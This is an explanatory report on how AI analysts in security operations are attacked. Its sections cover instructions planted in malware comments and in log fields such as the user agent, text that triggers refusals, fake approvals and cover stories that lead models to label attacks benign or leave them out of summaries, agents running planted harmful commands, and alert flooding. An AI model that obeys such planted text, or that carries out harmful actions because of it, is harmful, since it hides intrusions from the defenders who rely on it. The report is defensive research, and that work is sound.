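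The samples in the Talos study can't settle the question because of how the group found them. It uses CAIRN, a toolkit that searches records about files without downloading the files themselves, as Fetterman explained in *Introducing CAIRN* (2026). The records include readable text, antivirus labels and notes on what a file did in a sandbox. CAIRN has up to 24 search filters, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. Further rules then sort the results by the AI-related traces they contain, by signs of what the AI is for, and by known malware family. This is a sensible way to find malware quickly, but the filter for text addressed to AI would tend to miss anything that is encoded or doesn't look like a message.

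Searching for such text also produces false alarms. Many harmless programs contain instructions for language models, such as chatbots, programming assistants and the security tools that test them. If one in 1,000 harmless files contained such text, a company that scanned 100,000 files a day would get about 100 false alarms a day from this rule. Cloudflare warns about the problem and suggests comparing the text's description of the code with what the code does. FRUITSHELL would fail this test because its text describes it as a prime number generator, which it is not.

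Cloudflare's simplest recommendation is to remove all comments before the model sees the code. Little is lost, since comments have no effect when a script runs, and this would have dealt with both FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker. But the messages in Skynet and macOS.Gaslight are stored as data in compiled programs, among addresses, file names and other text that an analyst needs, so removing everything readable would remove much of the evidence. It also makes sense to scan comments before deleting them, because an attempt to influence the AI analyst is one of the better clues that a file is hostile.

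So Fetterman's argument gives defenders a useful place to look, but "always" is too strong. macOS.Gaslight's 38 messages were in the file during the month when VirusTotal's static engines failed to detect the malware. The engines could presumably have searched for the messages, but nobody had programmed them to do so.

### Why a refusal must never count as a clean verdict

An AI analyst can label a file malicious or harmless, or it can fail to give a usable answer, for example by refusing, crashing, running out of time or answering in the wrong format. The danger comes from the ordinary software that acts on the model's answer. If that software blocks a file only when it finds the word "malicious", it will let the file through when the model refuses to answer, just as it would if the model had labelled the file harmless.

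A security tool can let malware through by accident if its programmer never decided what should happen when the model fails to give a proper answer. The programmer might overlook this case after testing the tool on hundreds of files and getting a proper answer each time. In Cloudflare's experiment, two flagship models sometimes returned refusals or garbled text when a script contained 1,000 or more comments. A system that blocks only on a clear instruction would have let the script through in those cases, even though the models hadn't judged it safe.

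Counting failures separately also matters for anyone trying to measure the tool. Suppose a model examines 1,000 malicious files a month, and attackers then begin adding text that triggers refusals. The numbers are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Called malicious | 900 | 630 |
| Called harmless | 100 | 70 |
| No usable answer | 0 | 300 |
| Recall, counting only completed answers | 90% | 90% |
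| Recall, counting every file | 90% | 63% |

A dashboard that leaves out unfinished analyses would show no change while the number of missed threats rose from 100 to 370, which is a simple case of silent degradation. Researchers can make the same omission for legitimate reasons. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated how detection varied with the proportion of comments, so its figure of 99 per cent for heavily commented files covers only cases where a model gave a valid verdict.

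A refusal is also evidence that a file may be malicious. If 1,000 of 100,000 files are malicious, and a model refuses to analyse 10 per cent of the malicious files and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it will refuse 100 malicious files and 99 harmless ones. A file picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being malicious, but a refused file has a chance of about 50 per cent. Passing refused files as clean would therefore let through one of the most suspicious groups in the collection. The real rates will differ, but a refused file will still be more likely than average to be malicious as long as malicious files cause refusals more often than harmless ones do, which attackers are now working to ensure.

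AI analysts may make a similar mistake in their own reasoning, as the triage agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often did when a search returned nothing. An agent that stops early because of macOS.Gaslight's invented disk errors could make the same mistake if it reports finding no malicious behaviour without saying that it stopped early. The tool should therefore record how much of the file the model examined, as well as what it concluded. This would also help with the npm package, since a model that read only the padding could accurately report that it found nothing harmful.

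The safe course is to fail closed, preferably with a second check by a tool that doesn't read the file's text as language. A sandbox would run the GuardBreaker script and record it downloading a program, whatever the comment said. Another option is a model with different safety limits. *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (Bianco, 2026) argues that defenders need to be able to customise these limits for their own work. Customised limits should reduce refusals, but they wouldn't help with a full context window or a fake error message.

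Holding files causes delays, which attackers can also exploit. ESET expects some to steer AI agents towards steps that need human approval, just to slow them down. Treating every refusal as proof of malware would also be a mistake, because anyone who could slip a comment about weapons into a harmless program could then get it blocked. In 2013, crafted files similarly led Microsoft's antivirus software to flag Brother's printer installer. When a model refuses a file, the tool should record it as not yet examined.

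## Instructions hidden in security logs: a 2026 experiment

An attacker can get text to an AI analyst without delivering malware. Visiting the company's website is enough, because the web server logs every request and the visitor supplies part of the log entry.

### What an outsider can write in a log

When a browser requests a page, it tells the server which address it wants and describes itself in a short line of text called the user agent. This line normally names the browser and the operating system. Nothing forces it to be true, so an attacker's program can send a sentence addressed to a language model instead, and the server may record it word for word. The visitor has much less control over some other fields:

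| Field in the log | Who chooses the content |
|---|---|
| Time of the request | The server |
| Result, such as "page not found" | The server |
| Network address of the visitor | The visitor can switch addresses but can't write a sentence there |
| Web address requested | The visitor |
| User agent | The visitor |
| Username tried at login | The visitor |
| Text submitted in a form | The visitor |
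| Domain name looked up | Whoever makes the lookup |

Cloud storage has the same weakness. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that cloud providers record file names and user agents exactly as an intruder supplies them. They connected an AI agent to a decoy, a storage area that legitimate users have no reason to touch. They warn that a decoy can make the problem worse by giving intruders a place to leave text for the defender's model, and their prototype has no protection against this.

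Failed requests are especially useful to an attacker because software tends to record whatever caused an error. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues built a program that sends malformed requests to every part of a website it can find. Against a test copy of a social network, 120 requests left the attacker's text in 29 records.

A web page or shared document with hidden instructions does nothing until somebody opens it, but log entries routinely go to the SOC's tools. The more suspiciously a visitor behaves, the more likely an AI analyst is to read about it. Defenders also cannot discard all the text that outsiders write, because some of it is evidence of an attack, such as database commands that an intruder types into a search box.

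Researchers have shown the problem in at least one commercial product. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how the security company's researchers planted instructions in a log through the user agent. When a customer asked Google's assistant about recent activity, it read the entry and followed the instructions, which could make it display a convincing phishing link. The customer would see the planted text only by opening the details of the log entry. By March 2025 Google had stopped the assistant from displaying clickable links in log summaries. This deals with the phishing, but it wouldn't stop planted text from changing a summary of an attack.

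### The experiment

In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026), Pandey and Bhujang measured how often instructions hidden in security logs change a model's judgement. They generated artificial log entries for each condition, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious entries recorded common attacks such as password guessing, scanning for weaknesses and attempts to break into a database. They then added a passage to each malicious entry, in a randomly chosen field that an outsider could write to.

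GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, read the entries. Its task was to label each one (classification), describe it in prose (summary) or advise on a response (recommendation). The added text came in four kinds:

- a direct order to disregard earlier instructions and call the entry harmless
- a false claim of authority, as if somebody senior in the SOC had already approved the entry
- imitated formatting, which copies the markers at the end of a log and adds an invented verdict, as if the analysis were finished
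- an order made to look like encoded data

The researchers tested each kind with no defence and with three simple defences. The first labels every field and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. The second adds a keyword filter that blanks out likely instructions. The third combines labelled fields with restricted answers, so the model's output must fit a short list of permitted labels or prewritten sentences. With three tasks, this makes 48 conditions.

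For classification, Pandey and Bhujang report the suppression rate, the share of malicious entries that the model labels benign. Their broader measure, the injection success rate, is the same as the suppression rate for classification but also covers the other tasks. A recommendation counts as a success for the attacker if it advises no action or discourages escalation. A summary counts if it follows the planted instructions, leaves out the attack or wrongly concludes that the activity was harmless.

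| Task | Added text | No defence | Labelled fields | Keyword filter | Restricted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Direct order | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification | Imitated formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct order | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
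| Recommendation | Direct order | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all 12 combinations | | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The average includes the encoded-looking instructions, which never worked and have no separate rows in the table. These were plain text with a prefix that made them look encoded, so their failure is little evidence of how actually encoded instructions would perform. With 120 malicious entries per condition, the margin of error on the main results is about plus or minus 7 to 9 percentage points.

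### Lies worked better than orders

Direct orders never got a malicious entry labelled benign, while a false claim of authority succeeded 68 per cent of the time against the undefended model. Pandey and Bhujang think safety training has taught models to resist the familiar wording of direct orders. A note that a supervisor has approved the activity is harder to dismiss, because real approvals exist and an analyst would want to know about them.

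A suppression rate of 68 per cent leaves recall at 32 per cent or less, which would make the tool close to useless against this method if each intrusion left only one log entry. An intrusion usually leaves several. If it left five, each with an independent 68 per cent chance of being labelled benign, the tool would miss all five about 15 per cent of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because the attacker can repeat the same text in all five entries, so the verdicts wouldn't be independent.

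Pandey and Bhujang don't report how the model did on the same malicious entries without the added text, so some of the failures could be ordinary mistakes. There can't be many, though, because the encoded-looking instructions produced no failures, which suggests that the model recognised these attacks easily unless the added text changed its answer.

The drop in the average from 26.6 to 11.8 per cent overstates how well the defences protect against a sensible attacker, who wouldn't use the two techniques that rarely or never work. For false authority and imitated formatting alone, the average falls from 50.5 per cent to 23.5 per cent with restricted answers and 22.5 per cent with the keyword filter. That is still a large improvement, but the attacker succeeds almost a quarter of the time, and the figures don't show which defence is better. The researchers didn't test the two defences together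 or report how many harmless entries each one caused the model to flag.

### Summaries that leave out the attack

Imitated formatting corrupted 96 per cent of summaries without a defence, but the researchers found none with an explicit benign label. Instead, the model left out the attack, described it in milder terms or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitoring system that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

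The zero figure may be slightly too low. In the one example that Pandey and Bhujang print, the model describes an obvious database attack as routine traffic and writes that it "has been classified as benign". Their scoring presumably missed this label and perhaps others. The 96 per cent figure matters more in any case, because someone who reads only the summary is misled with or without the label.

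A model can also fail in more ways when writing a summary than when choosing one of a few labels, because it has to select which facts to mention and how much weight to give them. Planted text can influence those choices without appearing in the summary.

### When restricting the answer made things worse

Restricting answers as well as labelling fields roughly halved the damage to summaries compared with labelling alone. In classification, however, adding the restriction raised the success rate of false-authority attacks from 15 to 33 per cent, an increase too large to be due to chance.

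Pandey and Bhujang argue that the restriction comes too late. The model has already processed the false claim, and forcing it to choose between two labels then turns its uncertainty into "benign". This is plausible, but elsewhere they list the permitted labels as benign, suspicious and malicious. An uncertain model could have picked "suspicious", so there may be another cause.

Oddly, the keyword filter raised the success rate of direct orders against summaries from 5 to 15 per cent, perhaps because it removed the words that made an entry look suspicious. A later paper, *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026), found a much bigger effect of this kind when four newer models rated the severity of alerts that contained planted text. Removing the suspicious text, with no other change, made all four models do worse. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the wrong rating in 53 per cent of cases without the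 filter and 73 per cent with it. The filter had deleted some of the context that the model needed to recognise the attack.

### A simulation that was out of date

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simulated analyst, a program that uses success rates from earlier research to imitate a language model's decisions. It lets developers test their software without paying to run a real model. The simulation predicted that, without a defence, direct orders would get 92 per cent of malicious entries labelled benign, but the real figure was zero.

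It did better on imitated formatting in undefended summaries, where it predicted 95 per cent and the model scored 96. But across all the classification conditions, it was wrong by an average of 30 percentage points. The research behind it was done when direct orders worked well, so a SOC that relied on it would have concentrated on defending against direct orders after they had stopped working.

The same could happen to Pandey and Bhujang's own numbers. GPT-4o-mini is two generations old, the logs were artificial, and the model couldn't look anything up or take any action. The attacker couldn't adjust the text after seeing the model's answers. Newer models might resist better, but an attacker who can test and revise the text should succeed more often than one limited to fixed passages.

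### What happened with newer models

The newer models that Dai and Guerra-Manzanares tested were still vulnerable. Without a defence, they gave the wrong severity in 27 to 56 per cent of the attacked cases. That figure counts every wrong answer as a success for the attacker, including many errors that the models would have made without the attack. The researchers also compared each case with a clean version and found that the planted text turned a right answer into a wrong one in 19 to 25 per cent of cases. This second figure is fairer, and it is still high for a tool that decides which alerts people see.

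The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 on public security data, which is closer to real telemetry than generated entries are. With existing commercial or research filters in place, planted text still spoiled between 12.5 and 17.2 per cent of cases. Their own defence, which chooses a different safeguard for each task, cut this to 4.7 per cent. It relies on handwritten rules about particular kinds of attack, so it may work less well against attacks its designers didn't anticipate.

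The most recent evidence comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which simulated the telemetry of a very large company and used Gemini models, including Gemini 4, for triage. Without planted text, triage removed 90 per cent of false alarms, but it also removed every alert about 31 to 44 per cent of the real attacks it handled. That share rose when the fields that attackers write contained cover stories explaining the activity as legitimate work.

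Letting the model close an alert only when it was highly confident recovered about a third of the lost attacks, but an attacker who adapted the cover stories still succeeded. Canale then used a fixed policy to send the riskiest alerts straight to people and let Gemini 4 decide only the rest. Under this arrangement, the adaptive attacker erased none of the seven attacks it tried to hide. Seven is a very small sample, and an attacker with a true success rate of one in three would still fail all seven times about 6 per cent of the time. In three further simulations, the model erased four attacks.

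In most of these experiments, as in Pandey and Bhujang's, a believable lie worked better than a direct order. *ALIBI (2026)* reports the same pattern for malware, where a model may reject an order to call a file harmless but accept a coherent cover story. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares are the exception, as they found that direct cues were on average the strongest of their four kinds of attack. Their models had to choose a severity level, which may be easier to influence than a verdict on whether something is an attack.

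### Agents that can act on what they read

Planted text can do more harm when the model can run commands. Pasquini and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. They planted false explanations of a fault together with a harmful repair, such as installing an older version of a program with known security holes. The agents chose the harmful repair in 90 per cent of 180 trials. The researchers also tried standard prompt injections on the setup that had been easiest to fool. None worked, and the agent recognised the attack in more than half of those trials.

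Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, ran a similar test on eight models that could read cloud logs and issue commands. Each model was tested five times on each of 32 planted texts. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86 per cent of trials, GPT-4o in 53 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Results varied widely between models, so those for GPT-4o-mini shouldn't be generalised to all of them.

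Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but in 19 per cent of trials it ran some other command that Shah classed as dangerous. It never did so when the logs were harmless, so the planted text apparently still influenced it. Telling the agents to report their findings and leave repairs alone was an easy and effective precaution. With that instruction, every model ran the planted command in fewer than 2 per cent of trials except Llama, which still ran it in 30 per cent.

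Fake approvals also worked in *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), in which three small open models managed a simulated network. The models chose an unsafe action in 67.5 per cent of cases when the planted text was a blunt order and in 97.5 per cent when it cited a false approval, emergency or authority. When separate software checked each approval against a record that the attacker couldn't edit, none of the 240 attacks led to an unsafe action being carried out, even though the models were as easily fooled as before.

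Filters for prompt injection gave very uneven results. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, though both detected the same texts outside a log. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. A small open model detected 25 per cent of the hostile log entries by itself and 94.5 per cent with a filter that used further model calls. Together, the model and filter raised one false alarm in 1,000 harmless entries.

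The choice of texts probably explains most of the difference. Koutidis and colleagues took their texts mainly from public collections of prompts designed to make chatbots misbehave, which look out of place in a log, while Shah's texts imitated ordinary repair notes. The better filter also increased the time for a typical check from 0.3 to 14 seconds.

Pasquini and colleagues stopped all their attacks by replacing the text that outsiders write with neutral placeholders before the agent read the logs. This suits a repair agent, which seldom needs to know what a visitor typed, but it is harder for a SOC to copy. When Dai and Guerra-Manzanares applied a general text filter to the task of listing the suspicious addresses and domain names in an incident, the models succeeded in only 39 to 58 per cent of cases, because the filter had removed some of the items they were meant to list.

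All of this evidence comes from researchers attacking test systems or demonstrating a flaw to a vendor. It shows that the attack works, often with little effort, but not how often criminals use it against a SOC.

### Which task is most at risk?

Pandey and Bhujang conclude that summarising is the most vulnerable task. Attacks on the undefended model succeeded against 38 per cent of summaries, 21 per cent of labels and 21 per cent of recommendations, averaged over all four kinds of text. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares instead found severity ratings the most vulnerable. Their undefended models failed on 27 to 56 per cent of attacked severity ratings, but only 8 to 23 per cent of summaries and 6 to 13 per cent of recommendations.

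Differences in scoring explain at least part of the disagreement. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares passed a summary if it mentioned half of the key points, so one that left out the most alarming fact could still pass. A severity rating had to match exactly, so "high" instead of "critical" counted as a failure. In a separate check, raising the pass mark for summaries from 40 to 60 per cent of the key points lowered the undefended success rate from 83 to 70 per cent. Pandey and Bhujang were stricter about summaries but more lenient about labels, since an entry marked "suspicious" didn't count as suppressed.

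So neither ranking is a safe guide to which task a SOC should give to a model. The consequences differ more clearly than the success rates. A wrong label can remove an alert from the queue, but labelling errors are easy to measure by giving the tool entries with known answers and counting the mistakes. Bad recommendations were less common in both experiments, and they matter most where software carries them out without human approval. A misleading summary leaves the alert visible but gives the analyst a reason to ignore it. The analyst may notice the omission only by reading the original log, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

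## Flooding a security team with false alarms

An attacker who can't fool a tool's model can still overload the people behind it, by burying a real intrusion under false alarms.

### Stick and Snot

Two programs released in the early 2000s, Stick and Snot, made it easy to flood a security team with false alarms. They targeted network intrusion detectors, which compare passing traffic with signatures of known attacks. Snort, a popular detector, was free, so anyone could read its signatures. Stick and Snot used them to generate matching traffic, and could vary the sender's address so that blocking one source didn't help.

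*Fun with Packets*, by Stick's author, Giovanni, describes the tool as an attack on "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Organisations hire enough people for a normal load of alarms and cannot cope with a sudden surge. Giovanni reports that Stick set off more than 450 alarms within two seconds and kept the detector too busy to respond to the command to stop. A real attack would then be one entry in a list of 60,000. In *Re* (Cortez, 2001), a mailing-list reply, Giovanni also reported that a commercial detector, RealSecure 5.5, turned itself off during testing. According to SANS (2001), a US government centre warned about Stick that March, before the tool was released.

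Snort's developers responded by making version 1.8 ignore traffic outside established connections. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013) compares the old behaviour to letting a caller start talking without dialling. After the change, an attacker needed at least three packets per alarm and a machine on the target network that would answer. The change didn't work for every signature, because some real attacks fit in a single packet.

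Tedesco and Aickelin proposed limiting the rate of alerts instead. In their design, each alert uses one token, and the detector gets one new token a second and can save up to ten. In a test on a recorded 80-second flood, this cut the number of alerts from 300,299 to 109. But the detector discarded the rest, so if a real attack had set off the same kind of alert during the flood, that alert would almost certainly have been lost too. They also worked out that storing one copy of a repeated alert with a count would take no more space than discarding the repeats.

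### Few documented floods

Recent evidence of deliberate flooding is limited. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI includes "spamming AI system with chaff data" but rates it only "Feasible", which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as shown to work in a research or academic setting. The catalogue rates prompt injection in general as "Realized", meaning attackers have used it in a real incident.

The security company Security Arsenal (2026) writes that attackers now use the volume of alerts to exhaust analysts, and describes phishing investigations that stretch from five minutes to twelve hours. A long queue would cause the same delay even if no one had created it on purpose, so the delay is not evidence of a deliberate flood.

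Defenders were overloaded in October 2026, after the disclosure of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that one threat-intelligence team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed methods for exploiting such flaws, many of which didn't work. Palo Alto Networks said that investigations one consultant could once handle now needed between five and 20 people. An attacker could easily have gone unnoticed during this period, but Sabin doesn't describe anyone creating the false leads to distract defenders. None of these accounts documents a flood of false alarms aimed at an AI defence tool.

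### Two thousand alerts and time for 500

Suppose a team can investigate 500 alerts a day and receives 400, so it investigates them all. An attacker then adds 1,600 false alarms a day, bringing the total to 2,000. If the team picks alerts at random, each one now has a 25 per cent chance of being investigated.

The harm also outlasts the flood if the team keeps unread alerts for later. The backlog grows by 1,500 a day, so a five-day flood leaves 7,500 unread alerts. If the team has time to read only 100 extra alerts a day, it would need 75 days to clear them.

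An intrusion that sets off four alerts is harder to hide, since the team has about a 68 per cent chance of reading at least one. But analysts may read an alert without understanding it. *Probabilistic Modeling and Inference for Obfuscated Cyber Attack Sequences* points out that false alerts can separate the related steps of an attack, which makes its purpose harder to recognise. *RADAMS* (2021), a mathematical model of such distraction, also allows for analysts who abandon one alert when another arrives, or who finish an investigation without knowing whether the attack was real or a feint.

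Good ranking changes the odds a great deal. Say that four of the 2,000 alerts are real threats, and an AI tool marks each alert as urgent or routine. It marks 90 per cent of real threats as urgent, along with 10 per cent of false alarms. That makes about 203 urgent alerts. The team reads all of them and uses its remaining time on a random selection of the routine ones. The table shows how the result depends on whether the attacker can influence the ranking:

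| How the team chooses its 500 alerts | Chance that it reads a given real threat |
|---|---|
| At random | 25% |
| AI ranking that the attacker can't influence | 92% |
| AI ranking, but every added false alarm looks urgent | 27% |
| AI ranking, but the real threat looks routine | 17% |
| AI ranking, with both kinds of influence | 0% |

In the third row, 1,643 alerts are marked urgent and the team can read fewer than a third of them. In the fourth, the team would have done better by picking alerts at random, because the ranking puts the wrong ones first. With both kinds of influence, false alarms marked urgent take up the whole day and nobody opens the routine alerts.

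An attacker can make a real threat look routine in several ways. A false approval in a log entry might trick a language model into dismissing the threat, but other methods don't require tricking a model. *Black Hat USA 2025 Death by Noise* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, describes attackers who reach their goals while setting off only medium- and low-severity alerts.

### The noise that nobody planned

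The example generously assumes that the team starts with time to spare. Davison (2026), in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, reports on a survey of 250 IT and security professionals for Prophet Security, which promotes AI for investigating alerts. On average, their organisations left 28 per cent of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or resources. An investigation took about 75 minutes, so 500 full investigations a day would occupy 78 people working eight-hour shifts. Few companies have nearly that many people to investigate alerts, and a much smaller flood would overload most of them.

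Ordinary business activity causes much of a security team's alert load. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 115 million network alerts from one SOC over four years, an average of about 79,000 a day.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. The 99% figure is one analyst's estimate, not a measured rate. Another respondent reported that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate. Still, 14 of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed.

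The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two problems. Some alarms are wrong. One customer sold a type of table whose name resembled a database command, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Other alarms are correct but unimportant to the organisation, such as those about outdated versions of Java that a company has decided to keep. Alahmadi and colleagues call these benign triggers, and found that they accounted for most of the supposed false positives. A more accurate detector would stop the table alarms, but stopping the Java alarms requires information about what the company has chosen to accept.

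Companies' own use of AI now adds to the false alarms. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) presents a security vendor's review of about 16.9 million SOC alerts, of which some 73,000 came from the use of AI tools and agents. These AI-related alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026. The vendor classed 94.1 per cent of them as noise, 5.8 per cent as genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards off, and 0.02 per cent, or roughly 15 alerts, as real attacks.

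The false alarms came from normal business use. Programmers' AI agents open network tunnels, read stored passwords and download software, much as an intruder would. AI-related alerts are growing quickly but made up only 0.43 per cent of the total, so they are hardly a flood yet. The greater risk may be that analysts get used to dismissing them and could then miss an intruder who behaves like a coding agent.

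### Does AI triage remove the bottleneck?

Vendors hope that AI can examine everything and leave people only the real threats. Mike Nichols of Elastic calls this goal "Alert Zero", according to SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026).

AI that only helps people work faster won't raise the example team's capacity from 500 alerts to 2,000. In the survey that Davison describes, 72 per cent of organisations using AI in security operations had cut investigation time by at least a quarter, and 18 per cent by more than half. Cutting it by a quarter would raise the team's capacity to 667 alerts, and halving it would raise it to 1,000.

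An AI analyst that closes alerts by itself could process all 2,000 in under three hours at five seconds each, so 1,600 false alarms would hardly matter. But an attacker can send far more. Stick's rate was about 225 alarms a second, and keeping up would take more than 1,100 copies of the AI analyst running at once. If each analysis cost one cent (an invented price), a full day at that rate would cost the defender about $194,000, while the attacker would pay very little.

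Rate limits keep the bill down, but false alarms can use up the requests a service accepts each minute, leaving the real alert waiting in a queue. A tool that fails open at that point could let the threat through.

Defenders can avoid much of this work by grouping similar alerts before a model reads them, as Tedesco and Aickelin did by storing one copy of a repeated alert with a count. An attacker can respond by making the alerts differ. Defenders can then group alerts more loosely, which saves more work but makes it more likely that an alert about a real attack is grouped with false alarms.

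The last limit is how many alerts people can review. The redesigned triage agent that Tsegai and colleagues built wrongly escalated about 1.2 per cent of harmless alerts. At that rate, an attacker would need around 166,000 false alarms a day, instead of 1,600, to leave the example team with 2,000 items to review. That is a real improvement, but Stick could produce that many in just over 12 minutes. The 1.2 per cent also comes from ordinary alerts, whereas an attacker would choose ones that the agent tends to escalate.

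MITRE's description of flooding includes AI agents whose actions need human approval. An attacker could trigger so many requests that people spend their time reviewing them, or start approving them out of habit. Removing the approval step would solve that problem but let a misled agent act unchecked. AI triage therefore lets a team handle many more alerts, but human review still limits the number. The benefit depends on how well the tool groups alerts and how rarely it asks a person for help.

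### Rules that stay muted

People who get too many false alarms respond more slowly and are less likely to believe the next one, which is called alert fatigue. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that distrust of alarms may have played a part in the 2013 breach at the US retailer Target. A new detection tool caught the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's security staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Nobody is known to have flooded Target with false alarms, but a flood could create the same distrust.

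Too many alerts can also lead teams to disable detection rules. In Prophet Security's survey, 40 per cent of respondents said their organisations had disabled rules, or considered it, because they couldn't investigate the resulting alerts. The survey counted both groups together, so the share that disabled rules may be much lower. Sixty per cent said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident.

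Muting a rule can do more damage than the flood. Suppose a company faces 100 intrusions a year and its tools catch 90, including ten that only one noisy rule detects. An attacker floods that rule with false alarms for a weekend, and the tired team mutes it. Recall falls from 90 to 80 per cent and stays there after the flood ends. But fewer alerts arrive and precision probably rises, so performance looks better on the dashboard. Raising a classifier's threshold has a similar effect.

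This danger dates back to Stick. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) described how attackers could use deliberate false alarms, which they called "squealing", to get defenders' alarms disabled and then attack while they were off. Giovanni warned that detectors which learn what is normal would gradually give repeated false alarms a lower priority, creating an opportunity for a real attack of the same kind. A modern AI tool that learns from analysts' decisions could have the same weakness. If analysts close 1,600 false alarms in bulk and the tool learns from each closure, the flood also poisons its training data.

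A temporary rate limit is therefore safer than muting a rule. It may lose alerts during the flood, but alerts get through again once the flood stops, whereas a muted rule stays off until somebody remembers to turn it back on.

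## How defenders can tell that a tool is getting worse

A missed attack raises no alert, so a tool that starts missing more of them looks almost the same as before. Take the company from the base-rate example, which records 1,000,000 events a day, 100 of them malicious. Its detector has a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and something cuts its recall from 99 to 80 per cent:

| | Recall of 99% | Recall of 80% |
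|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged | 99 | 80 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total alerts | 10,098 | 10,079 |
| Threats missed | 1 | 20 |

The company now misses 20 threats a day instead of one, but total alerts fall by only 0.2 per cent. The number of false alarms would vary by about 100 from day to day through chance alone. Even if nothing else in the company changed, the team would need more than three months of daily counts to clearly distinguish a fall of 19 alerts a day from this random variation.

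The team would have to investigate all 10,000 alerts to notice that confirmed attacks had fallen from 99 to 80, and even then, the drop might only mean that attackers were less active.

### What teams measure now

Most security teams track measures that would not reveal that a tool is getting worse. In the SANS survey, Bromiley lists savings in time and money as the most common measure, followed by the reduction in false alarms (41 per cent). A tool that stopped flagging anything would score very well on both. Fewer teams track precision (37 per cent), recall (25 per cent) or the false-positive rate (17 per cent). The recall figure may be too high, since a team can calculate recall only if it can find the attacks its tool missed, and the survey results don't show how these teams do that.

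SANS also asked how teams check their AI tools. Periodic reviews were the most common (52 per cent), followed by post-mortems after incidents (49 per cent), running AI in parallel with traditional systems (41 per cent) and comparison with industry benchmarks (29 per cent). A post-mortem starts only after an attack has succeeded and somebody has found it. If reviews are quarterly, a tool can stay broken for up to three months before anyone checks it. Bromiley considers parallel running the most rigorous of these methods, which seems right, but most teams don't do it.

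In Darktrace's survey, 42 per cent of respondents said their company had model monitoring or drift detection to protect against the risks of generative AI. The question covered all of a company's AI, so the share of companies that monitor their defence tools this way could be higher or lower.

### Items with known answers

A team can measure recall directly by making its own test threats and sending them to the tool. These canary tests use harmless items with a known correct verdict, such as an email that copies a real phishing message but links to a page the company owns. The team can also include ordinary items to check for false alarms.

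A small set of canaries gives only a rough estimate of how many threats a tool catches. If the tool catches a share *p* of threats, its score on *n* canaries has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is roughly how far the score will typically be from the true rate. With 100 canaries and an expected recall of 95 per cent, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. A drop to 85 per cent therefore stands out, because a tool whose recall was still 95 per cent would score that low or lower only about once in 7,000 tests.

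With 20 canaries, the standard error is about 4.9 points. The same drop means 17 correct answers instead of 19. A healthy tool would get 17 or fewer right in about 8 per cent of tests, so a team that tested weekly would get about four false alarms a year.

These figures assume a fresh selection of canaries for each test. Reusing the same canaries lets the team compare results item by item, which is more precise. A fixed classifier gives the same file the same score every time, so a single changed verdict shows that the tool or its inputs have changed. A language model's answers can vary by chance, so the team must first run each canary several times to learn how much variation is normal.

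An average can also hide a failure on one type of threat. If three of the 100 canaries are PDF files and the tool stops detecting malicious PDFs, the score falls by only three points. The team should look at the results for each type of threat separately, and needs enough canaries of each type for those results to be meaningful. A canary also tests only the part of the chain that it passes through. If staff paste a canary email straight into the AI analyst, they won't discover that reported emails have stopped reaching it.

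Attack simulation tests more of the detection chain. Staff or contractors carry out the steps of an intrusion on the company's own systems, without doing the damage, and check which steps come to a human's attention. This can expose a dead sensor, a rule that somebody muted months ago, or an AI analyst that closes the wrong alerts.

The main weakness of testing with simulated attacks is the small number of tests. If a tool's recall has fallen to 80 per cent, it will still catch ten out of ten simulated attacks about 11 per cent of the time. Automation could make simulations much cheaper, and 61 per cent of practitioners in the SANS survey already used AI in red teaming, where security staff play the attacker. But frequent automated attacks could damage live systems, and 52 per cent named preventing such damage as a challenge.

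### A second system

Defenders can run a second system on the same items and, where the two disagree, work out which one was wrong. This method requires no planted threats.

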